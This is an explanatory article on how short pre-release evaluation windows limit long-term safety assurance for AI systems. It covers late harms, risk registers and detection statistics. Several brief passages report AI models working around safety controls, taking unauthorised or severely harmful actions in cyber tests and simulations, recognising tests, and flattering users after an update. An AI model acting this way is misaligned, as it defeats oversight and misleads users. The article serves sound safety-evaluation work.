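# Long-term safety assurance for AI systems under short evaluation cycles

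## How AI systems are reviewed before release and how long the reviews last

Long-term safety assurance for AI systems is the work of showing that a system will stay acceptably safe over the months or years in which people use it. Much of the evidence comes from short tests before release. Outside evaluators have often had between three days and three weeks to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Some harms do not show up in that time. They may be too rare to appear in a small sample, build up slowly in the people who use the system, or come from a later change to it. Others go unnoticed in the system's output, such as code that fails a year later.

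### The basic terms

Suppose a school district buys an AI tutor to help pupils with their mathematics homework. Its developer tests it for two weeks before any pupil uses it. This testing is *pre-deployment evaluation*, and the time between the evaluators getting access and the decision to release, here two weeks, is the *review window*. Pupils start using the tutor in September and like it. In June, those who relied on it most do badly in an exam they have to sit without it. The district has found a *late harm*, a harm that becomes visible only after the review window has closed. Its *latency*, the time from first use to when the harm becomes visible, was nine months. Finding other late harms depends less on time than on *exposure*, the amount of observed use, counted in conversations, tasks, users or hours. If the tutor gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 2,000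 conversations will probably miss it.

The district has ways to learn sooner. It can use a *staged release*, starting with one school and expanding only if things go well there. It can run an *A/B test*, giving randomly chosen pupils different versions of the tutor and comparing the results. It can also keep a *holdback group* on the old version, perhaps for the whole school year, so that slow effects show up in the comparison. Since exam results take months, the district might track weekly quiz marks as a *surrogate outcome*, an early measure that helps predict a later outcome. Quiz marks could mislead here if pupils do the quizzes with the tutor open. *Post-deployment monitoring* is any measurement of the tutor and its effects after it goes into use.

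Meanwhile the tutor and its surroundings change. The syllabus is revised, the company adds web search, and pupils swap tricks for getting full answers. Such *drift* makes the original test results less valid. *Maintenance* is the work of keeping the released system safe despite these changes, by fixing faults, updating tests and repairing safeguards. Tests can also mislead from the start if the model shows *evaluation awareness*, which means that it recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. The district wants *assurance*, meaning a reasoned, evidence-based case that the tutor is acceptably safe for a stated use and period, such as homework help for one school year.

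### Who checks what, and who decides

The developer does most of the testing and publishes the results with the release, in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks (such as help with biological weapons), hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model uses tools to carry out tasks, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capability. Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house, some of them on earlier snapshots (versions of the model saved during training).

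Staff also used the model in their daily work before release. Monitoring caught it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a rate that only a large amount of use could reveal. Although Anthropic had access to the model for longer than anyone else, it conceded that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for the older Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less.

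Outside evaluators ask narrower questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, examined only whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment. Evaluators also use evidence beyond their own tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summaries, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

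The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it wrote that outside evaluations can check a company's claims and help it improve its safeguards, but that the science is not yet mature enough for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

A deploying organisation, such as a bank or the school district above, has to check the whole service, which includes the model and the organisation's own instructions, data, tools and staff. Anthropic found that standing safety instructions improved how its own chat product handled harmful requests, so an organisation that writes different instructions may get different behaviour from the same model. Miriam Vogel, head of the governance group EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people encounter AI through such organisations.

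The developer decides whether to release a model. Anthropic writes that it considers outside testers' input in its launch decisions. It held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the jump in capability too large. Governments can ask to review models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with developers that allow tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A 2026 executive order gives the White House up to 30 days to review a frontier model, but Hayes, Jolson and colleagues' *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes the arrangement as voluntary.

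Organisations then decide for themselves whether to use a system. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stays off for business customers until their administrators enable it, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

AI systems keep changing after release. AISI lists later changes that could require a new test: updates to the model, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning (further training) for a specialist field, and longer context windows, which let the model take in more text at once. Outsiders also build new agent software around models and find new ways past their safeguards. The number of users can grow very fast too. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days.

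### The record of review windows

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to days for its new model, o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests, which need custom data and fine-tuning, only on older and less capable models. OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

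*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not state how long any of them had access. METR put its own work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini at three weeks, while OpenAI's system card gives 15 days. Other testers may well have had only days. The contrast in "six months to days" is less clear than it sounds, because it compares the length of a whole testing programme with the time that individual testers had.

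miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it, and advises readers to verify entries against the originals. The windows below come from that list as far as GPT-5.5; METR published the last two. The final column counts Mondays to Fridays, with a range where a "day" could be a calendar day or a working day.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Documented window | Weekdays |
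|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | 5–7 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks of work | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks of work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing | 6–8 |
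| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days of access | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days of access | 10 |

The usual yardstick for review length is 20 business days, or four weeks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 says at least that long is appropriate for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, says that substantially new systems often need it. No working period in the table reaches 20 days, and the two from September 2026 are half that long. The Code's wording allows exceptions, so a shorter window does not by itself breach it. The table does not show a steady decline in review time. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024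 than with Mythos 5.1 two years later, and the evidence for a steep fall comes mostly from GPT-4.

Evaluators may have access to a model for much longer than they spend testing it. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but its evaluation took three weeks and it shared preliminary results on 1 August. CAISI's one-week window with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hours of work can be more informative than the length of access or the number of days spent testing, but developers seldom publish them. Anthropic publishes them for one contractor, Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours (roughly two working weeks for one person) attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests.

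AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which left room for little beyond quick automated tests. AISI estimates that these tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and that the deepest expert testing can take several weeks. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, received its first version of the model 12 days before launch and had less time than that for testing. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

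An evaluator can gain time by starting earlier, but then it tests an earlier version of the model. METR (2026) based its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and dated them 23 September. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The value of such a test depends on how much the model changed before release, which outsiders usually cannot see.

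The length of many reviews is undisclosed. miclchen left out every model without a published review length, so the table may not represent the industry. METR (2026) did not state how long its review of Claude Mythos 5 lasted. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

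### Why the windows are short

The first reason given for short reviews is competition. The *Financial Times*' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. If a developer tests for an extra week, a rival may release first, and the developer bears that risk alone.

Evaluators have little leverage to ask for more time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days where they used to have weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the windows are short because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A developer can also refuse access altogether. Ticong (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during a cyber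 test.

Usage limits and rising costs restrict how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers and soon hit its usage caps, which rules out large test runs. Costs are rising because harder tests use more computing power and new test material is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a benchmark built on undisclosed software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

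Some evaluators want to change when testing happens. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the final version is too late, since a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. It calls for outside evaluators to work within the developer, with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Others propose a compulsory minimum wait before internal deployment; *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at ten days.

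### The case for releasing quickly

Users also go without a new model's abilities while it waits for review. According to Anthropic, during prerelease testing the 5.2 models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Hayes and colleagues warn companies that build on frontier models that the 30-day government review could delay their access to new ones.

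Quick releases can also bring fixes sooner. Fable 5.1 blocked far less legitimate defensive security work than Fable 5. Ticong reports that in a simulation Anthropic ran after the AISI incident, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. On those figures, a longer review would have kept users on the worse model for longer. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. Newer models are also not always safer. Anthropic's own audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, an earlier release.

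The argument for speed is strongest for faults that users notice immediately, such as a filter that blocks harmless requests, and much weaker for harms that take a long time to appear. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1. At that pace, a harm that takes nine months to appear would surface several versions later, and the developer would have to work out which version caused it and whether the current one still does.

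## Listing the harms that can appear after the review

An organisation can plan for a late harm only if someone has written it down. The usual tool is a risk register, a list with one row for each thing that could go wrong. For late harms, each row should give the harm, how long it may take to appear, its first visible sign, and an owner, a named person who watches for that sign and has the authority to act on it.

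The school district with the AI tutor would start with the use it wants assurance for, homework help for one school year, and ask which harms two weeks of testing could not have shown. Most of these harms have one of five causes: rare events, failures that grow within a long conversation or task, changes in users, changes in the system or its surroundings, and problems left in the work the system produces.

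The cause determines what kind of checking would help. Running a million short conversations can reveal a rare fault, but it cannot show what the tutor does after 200 messages or whether pupils can still solve equations without it.

### Rare events

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are some of the few public figures on how often serious situations arise in ordinary use. If pupils resembled ChatGPT's users, a two-week trial with 500 of them would include one or two who showed suicidal intent, while a district with 20,000 pupils would have about 30 every week. Even if the tutor handled one in five of these conversations badly, the trial would probably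 end before anyone saw a failure.

These rates are hard to measure. If 15 users in 10,000 are at risk, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces about 100 false alarms. OpenAI describes this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The clinicians who graded the model's responses also sometimes disagreed on what a good answer is, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

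Testers can study rare situations by writing the difficult conversations themselves. OpenAI built a set of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. In its automated grading, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Such a test measures how a model behaves once the rare situation has arisen, but not how often real users reach it. OpenAI notes that the error rates do not represent average use, because it chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

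Testers also write tests only for situations they can imagine. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that in-house testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will take an answer. It cites a case from December 2021 in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. A register should therefore list unusual users as well as unusual events. For the tutor, that means the youngest pupils and pupils in distress.

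### Failures that grow within a conversation or task

Some failures can occur soon after release, but only late in a long conversation. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this over time, but did not state how long a conversation had to be for the failure to occur or how often it happened.

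Two months later OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later training for a related problem, in which each message looks harmless and the risk becomes clear only when the messages are read together. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

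The warning signs may also appear in an earlier, separate conversation. For these cases, OpenAI added short notes about safety-relevant context, which the system keeps for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI reported these gains without the starting rates, so their size is hard to judge. An improvement of 50% could take a model from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests were in-house simulations of hard cases and do not measure harm to real users. Still, gains this large, seven months after the 95% result, suggest that a high score on one set of long conversations is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

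Agents that carry out long tasks may show a similar pattern. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models develop 100 codebases towards a later version in up to 20 rounds of changes. As the rounds went on, changes became more likely to break something that had worked before, but only for 12 of the 20 models, and the researchers suspect that the later rounds simply contained harder work.

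Latency for this kind of harm is better counted in messages or steps than in days. The register should also record the longest conversation or task that the reviewers tested, because their evidence doesn't cover longer ones.

### Changes in users

The people who use an AI system can change over time even if its answers stay the same. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

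People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, after adjustment for their starting levels. The voice versions looked better than text at first, but their advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial cannot show that heavy use caused any of this. Participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to one for longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the season. Average use was also light, at just over five minutes a day.

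*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did have a comparison group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming.

Neither trial gives good evidence that a few weeks of light use harms the average person. Much less is known about heavy users over longer periods, and an average across all users would hide any harm to them, so they need their own row in the register. Even a four-week trial is longer than any of the documented testing windows.

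Users may also lose a skill without noticing. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

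The 95% confidence interval for that drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody randomised the clinics or the patients, and a different mix of patients could have produced some or all of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

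The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Polish estimate has its own interval of 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps with the Norwegian one. The studies also measured different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Loss of skill belongs in the register as a possibility that one study supports and another does not.

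People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but they were not significantly faster at the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors, according to Anthropic's summary.

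Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups by their pattern of use. Average scores were 65% or higher in the three groups that asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and below 40% in the three that relied on the assistant to write or fix it. The groups were small and self-selected, so more capable developers may have chosen the better habits. The quiz also measured only what people had learned in about half an hour, right after the task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last or grow over a year of work.

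A gap in people's ability to find errors is a safety problem as well as a training problem, because many organisations count on staff to catch the AI's mistakes. It is also hard to detect without a record of how people performed before they used the AI. Both colonoscopy studies depended on such records. The school district would need to test pupils in mathematics without the tutor in September, before they start to use it, and preferably give the same test at a school that does not have the tutor.

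Studying skill also takes a long time. On average, the experienced Norwegian doctors did their final-phase examinations about a year after their first, and the less experienced doctors did theirs about two years after.

### Changes in the system or its surroundings

Reviewers test one version of a system in one setting. The version can change, as when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, or when infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers later that year. The setting can also change, sometimes without anyone deciding to change it.

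*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a decline in human code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026 each reviewer had about twice as many code changes to check. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. An assurance that relied on human review in early 2025 would have been out of date a year later, even if the AI model had stayed the same.

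People may also use a system in ways its maker did not expect. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Manufacturers later recalled 43 of them. Problems with how people used the device came up in 12 of the recalls, slightly more than software faults (11) or wrong output (10). Testing the software alone would miss many of these usage problems.

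Attackers also adapt. Williams and Scurrell cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025.

Rows of this kind most often lack an owner. The developer controls the model, the deploying organisation controls its staff and data, and neither controls the attackers. Even in medicine, which is regulated more strictly than most fields, a 2026 study cited by Williams and Scurrell found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

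### Costs left in the work produced

An AI system can produce work that passes every check but causes trouble later. Most of the evidence is about code, because people keep changing code for years. Suppose an agent writes a search tool for Python files and scatters Python-specific rules throughout the program. The tool works, but someone who later wants it to search five other languages may have to rewrite most of it.

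That example comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet requirements it had not seen before. It started each stage without the previous conversation, so a lengthening conversation cannot explain the results.

The researchers measured how far complexity had piled up in a few functions, the units into which programmers divide code. They called this erosion. They gave each function a "mass":

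mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. A function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. If the other functions all have 10 or fewer paths and their masses add up to 240, erosion is 160 out of 400, or 40%.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-maintained projects, which degraded less often and by less over their histories. Instructions to write clean code reduced the initial erosion but did not slow its growth. No model solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. This last measure is strict by design, since a mistake at an early stage can count against every later one.

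Chen and colleagues found similar weaknesses with SWE-CI, a benchmark whose tasks cover an average of 233 days of real development history. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, managed more than half. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than human programmers on formatting and naming, but all 20 scored worse on deeper maintainability, so a quick human review could easily miss the problem. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same developer, and developers have since released stronger models than either benchmark tested, so today's rates are probably better.

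Complex code is harmful only if it makes later work harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this by having agents make the same change to two versions of a program, one written by a human and one by an agent. Both versions passed the same tests before the change. Agents did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. But standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. This weakens the case for using a rise in erosion to predict later problems.

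In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once on top of the original developers' changes and once on top of their own. The share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and 14 points lower when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

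Most of the damage came from faults that could have been found before the next task began. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier code was already failing earlier tests at that point. When the code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared.

Patel and colleagues found a penalty even though their agents' code had passed its tests, so the two studies do not fully agree. The size of the changes may explain the difference. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' study touched 17 lines in one file, while the largest drop in Patel and colleagues' study came from a benchmark with longer changes across several files. For small changes, at least, an organisation can catch much of this harm early by rerunning all the old tests after every change, but larger changes may cause harm that the tests do not cover.

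Results from a real company look better than the benchmark results. A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer was no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

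But reversals are a narrow measure of quality because they count only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo, and developers often repair a fault instead. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or new ones. Much of the AI-written code was also recent, as its share of all changes rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end the following April. The company's record is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but problems that take a year to appear would not yet have shown up in it.

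### How often medicine finds harms late

Records in medicine give a base rate for late harms, the share of approved products that later turn out to have a safety problem. Nobody has a comparable count for AI systems in general.

Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge's report on a 2017 study by Downing, Ross and colleagues. The researchers followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one withdrawal for safety reasons, new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or official safety communication. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

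Cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on the basis of surrogate outcomes, had problems sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 such drugs (69%) had a later safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. This share is higher than the one Downing and colleagues found largely because the newer paper uses a wider definition, which includes ordinary new warnings. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had an event that Downing and colleagues would have counted.

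The AI devices that the FDA has cleared are a closer comparison. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 of them to recall records and found that manufacturers had recalled 60. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance, which is about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so more than half of the devices recalled in the first five years have no recall in the first year. Ren and colleagues, using a slightly different set of devices, found a median time to recall of 458 days.

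These percentages do not transfer directly to chatbots or coding agents, because a developer may replace an AI model within months, while a drug stays the same chemical for decades. Manufacturers of medical devices must also report certain problems to the FDA, and a harm that nobody has to report can go uncounted for longer. The timing of the discoveries is more useful. In medicine, it is common to first discover a harm after one to four years, even with longer trials than AI developers run, so a first year without reports of a harm is a poor reason to delete its row from the register.

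### A register for the school district

The district's register could look like the one below. It assumes 20,000 pupils and includes a coding agent that the district's IT staff use to maintain the software linking the tutor to pupil records. The latencies are planning estimates, which the district should correct as it learns more. Each sign has to be something a person can look for, so "Pupils become dependent" is too vague, because no one could tell when it had happened.

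| Harm | Latency | First visible sign | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor responds badly to a pupil who mentions suicide | Weeks, with perhaps 30 such pupils a week | A flagged conversation, or a report from a parent or teacher | The district's child protection lead |
| The tutor's safeguards weaken in long conversations | Days, once pupils go past the longest conversation tested | An unsafe answer in a weekly sample of the longest conversations | A named safety contact at the developer |
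| Pupils who rely on the tutor learn less mathematics | Up to nine months | Lower marks than in September on a monthly quiz without the tutor | The district's head of mathematics |
| A model update or new feature makes answers worse | Days after the change, which may come at any time of year | More wrong answers on a fixed set of questions that staff rerun after every change | The manager of the tutor contract |
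| Agent-written code makes the link to pupil records fail | Until someone next changes the code, possibly a year or more | An old test that fails after a new change | The IT employee who maintains the link |

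## Working out what a short test can rule out

For each harm in the register, the district can work out whether its two-week trial had a realistic chance of revealing it. That depends on how often the harm occurs, how long it takes to appear, and how much use the trial covered.

### The rule of three

The simplest case is a harm that appears at once, such as a dangerous answer. Suppose each conversation has the same small probability p of containing one, and the outcome of one conversation has no bearing on the next. The probability that n conversations all go well is then (1 − p)^n. Even a fairly unsafe tutor can get through a test by luck, so evaluators look for the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

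(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a test of 2,000 conversations produces no dangerous answers, the upper bound on their rate is 1 in 667 conversations. If each of the district's 20,000 pupils has three conversations a week, that rate would mean 90 dangerous answers a week. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the district would need about 300,000 conversations with no dangerous answers.

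The 95% means that a tutor with a failure rate of 1 in 667 would pass a test of this size one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the tutor is safe. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the bound rises to 4.6. At 95% confidence with one failure, it is 4.7, so a single dangerous answer in 300,000 conversations raises the upper bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 63,000.

### Adding latency

Many late harms take time to appear, so the number of users is only part of the calculation. Let p now be the share of users whom the system eventually harms, and F(w) the share of those harms that are visible by day w. Evaluators who watch N users for w days should expect to see N × p × F(w) cases. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number has to be about 3, so

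N ≈ 3 / (p × F(w))

The simplest assumption about timing is exponential onset, in which a harm that has not yet appeared is equally likely to appear on each day that follows. If the mean latency is 180 days,

F(w) = 1 − e^(−w/180)

A 7-day window then shows about 4% of the eventual harms, and a 28-day window about 14%. If the system eventually harms 1 user in 10,000, a test needs about 790,000 users over 7 days, or 210,000 over 28 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. These user counts assume everyone starts on the first day. If users join evenly through the window, the counts roughly double, because the average user is observed for only half the window.

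The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a clean trial. With 500 pupils over 14 days, F(14) is 7.5%, so the bound is 3 / (500 × 0.075), or 8%. A tutor that would eventually harm 8% of the district's 20,000 pupils, or 1,600, has a one in twenty chance of passing this trial.

Exponential onset is a generous assumption for harms that build up gradually, because it puts some cases in the first few days. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, allows the risk to change over time:

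F(w) = 1 − e^(−(w/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the curve is exponential. When k is above 1, the risk starts low and grows. The table compares exponential onset with gradual onset, where k is 3 and s is 202 days. In both cases, the mean latency is 180 days and the system eventually harms 1 user in 10,000.

| Window | Visible, exponential onset | Users needed | Visible, gradual onset | Users needed |
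|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.8% | 790,000 | 0.004% | 715 million |
| 28 days | 14% | 210,000 | 0.27% | 11 million |
| 90 days | 39% | 76,000 | 8.5% | 350,000 |
| 180 days | 63% | 47,000 | 51% | 59,000 |

After 180 days the choice of curve makes little difference, but after 7 days it changes the answer about 900-fold. A clean one-week test cannot show which curve is right, so evaluators have to choose one from outside knowledge, such as the latencies in the register, and should try more than one curve.

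More users can compensate for a short window only if some cases appear within it. If a harm takes at least 60 days to appear, F(28) and the expected number of cases are both zero, whether the test has a thousand users or a hundred million. Any harm the tutor does to results on a June exam is of this kind. The district can only detect it by watching for longer or finding an earlier sign of it.

Drug developers have long had to consider the number of patients and the length of treatment separately. In its guidance, the FDA expects about 1,500 people to take a new drug before approval, but accepts as few as 100 taking it for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the one-year rate is no more than 3% according to the guidance, which matches the rule of three. For side effects that appear quickly, 1,500 people without one would give an upper bound of 0.2%.

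### Tasks that are longer than the test

An agent that does well on one-hour tasks may still fail at a task that would take a person several months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extrapolate. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute of work. Time is measured by how long a person would need for the work, not how long the agent takes.

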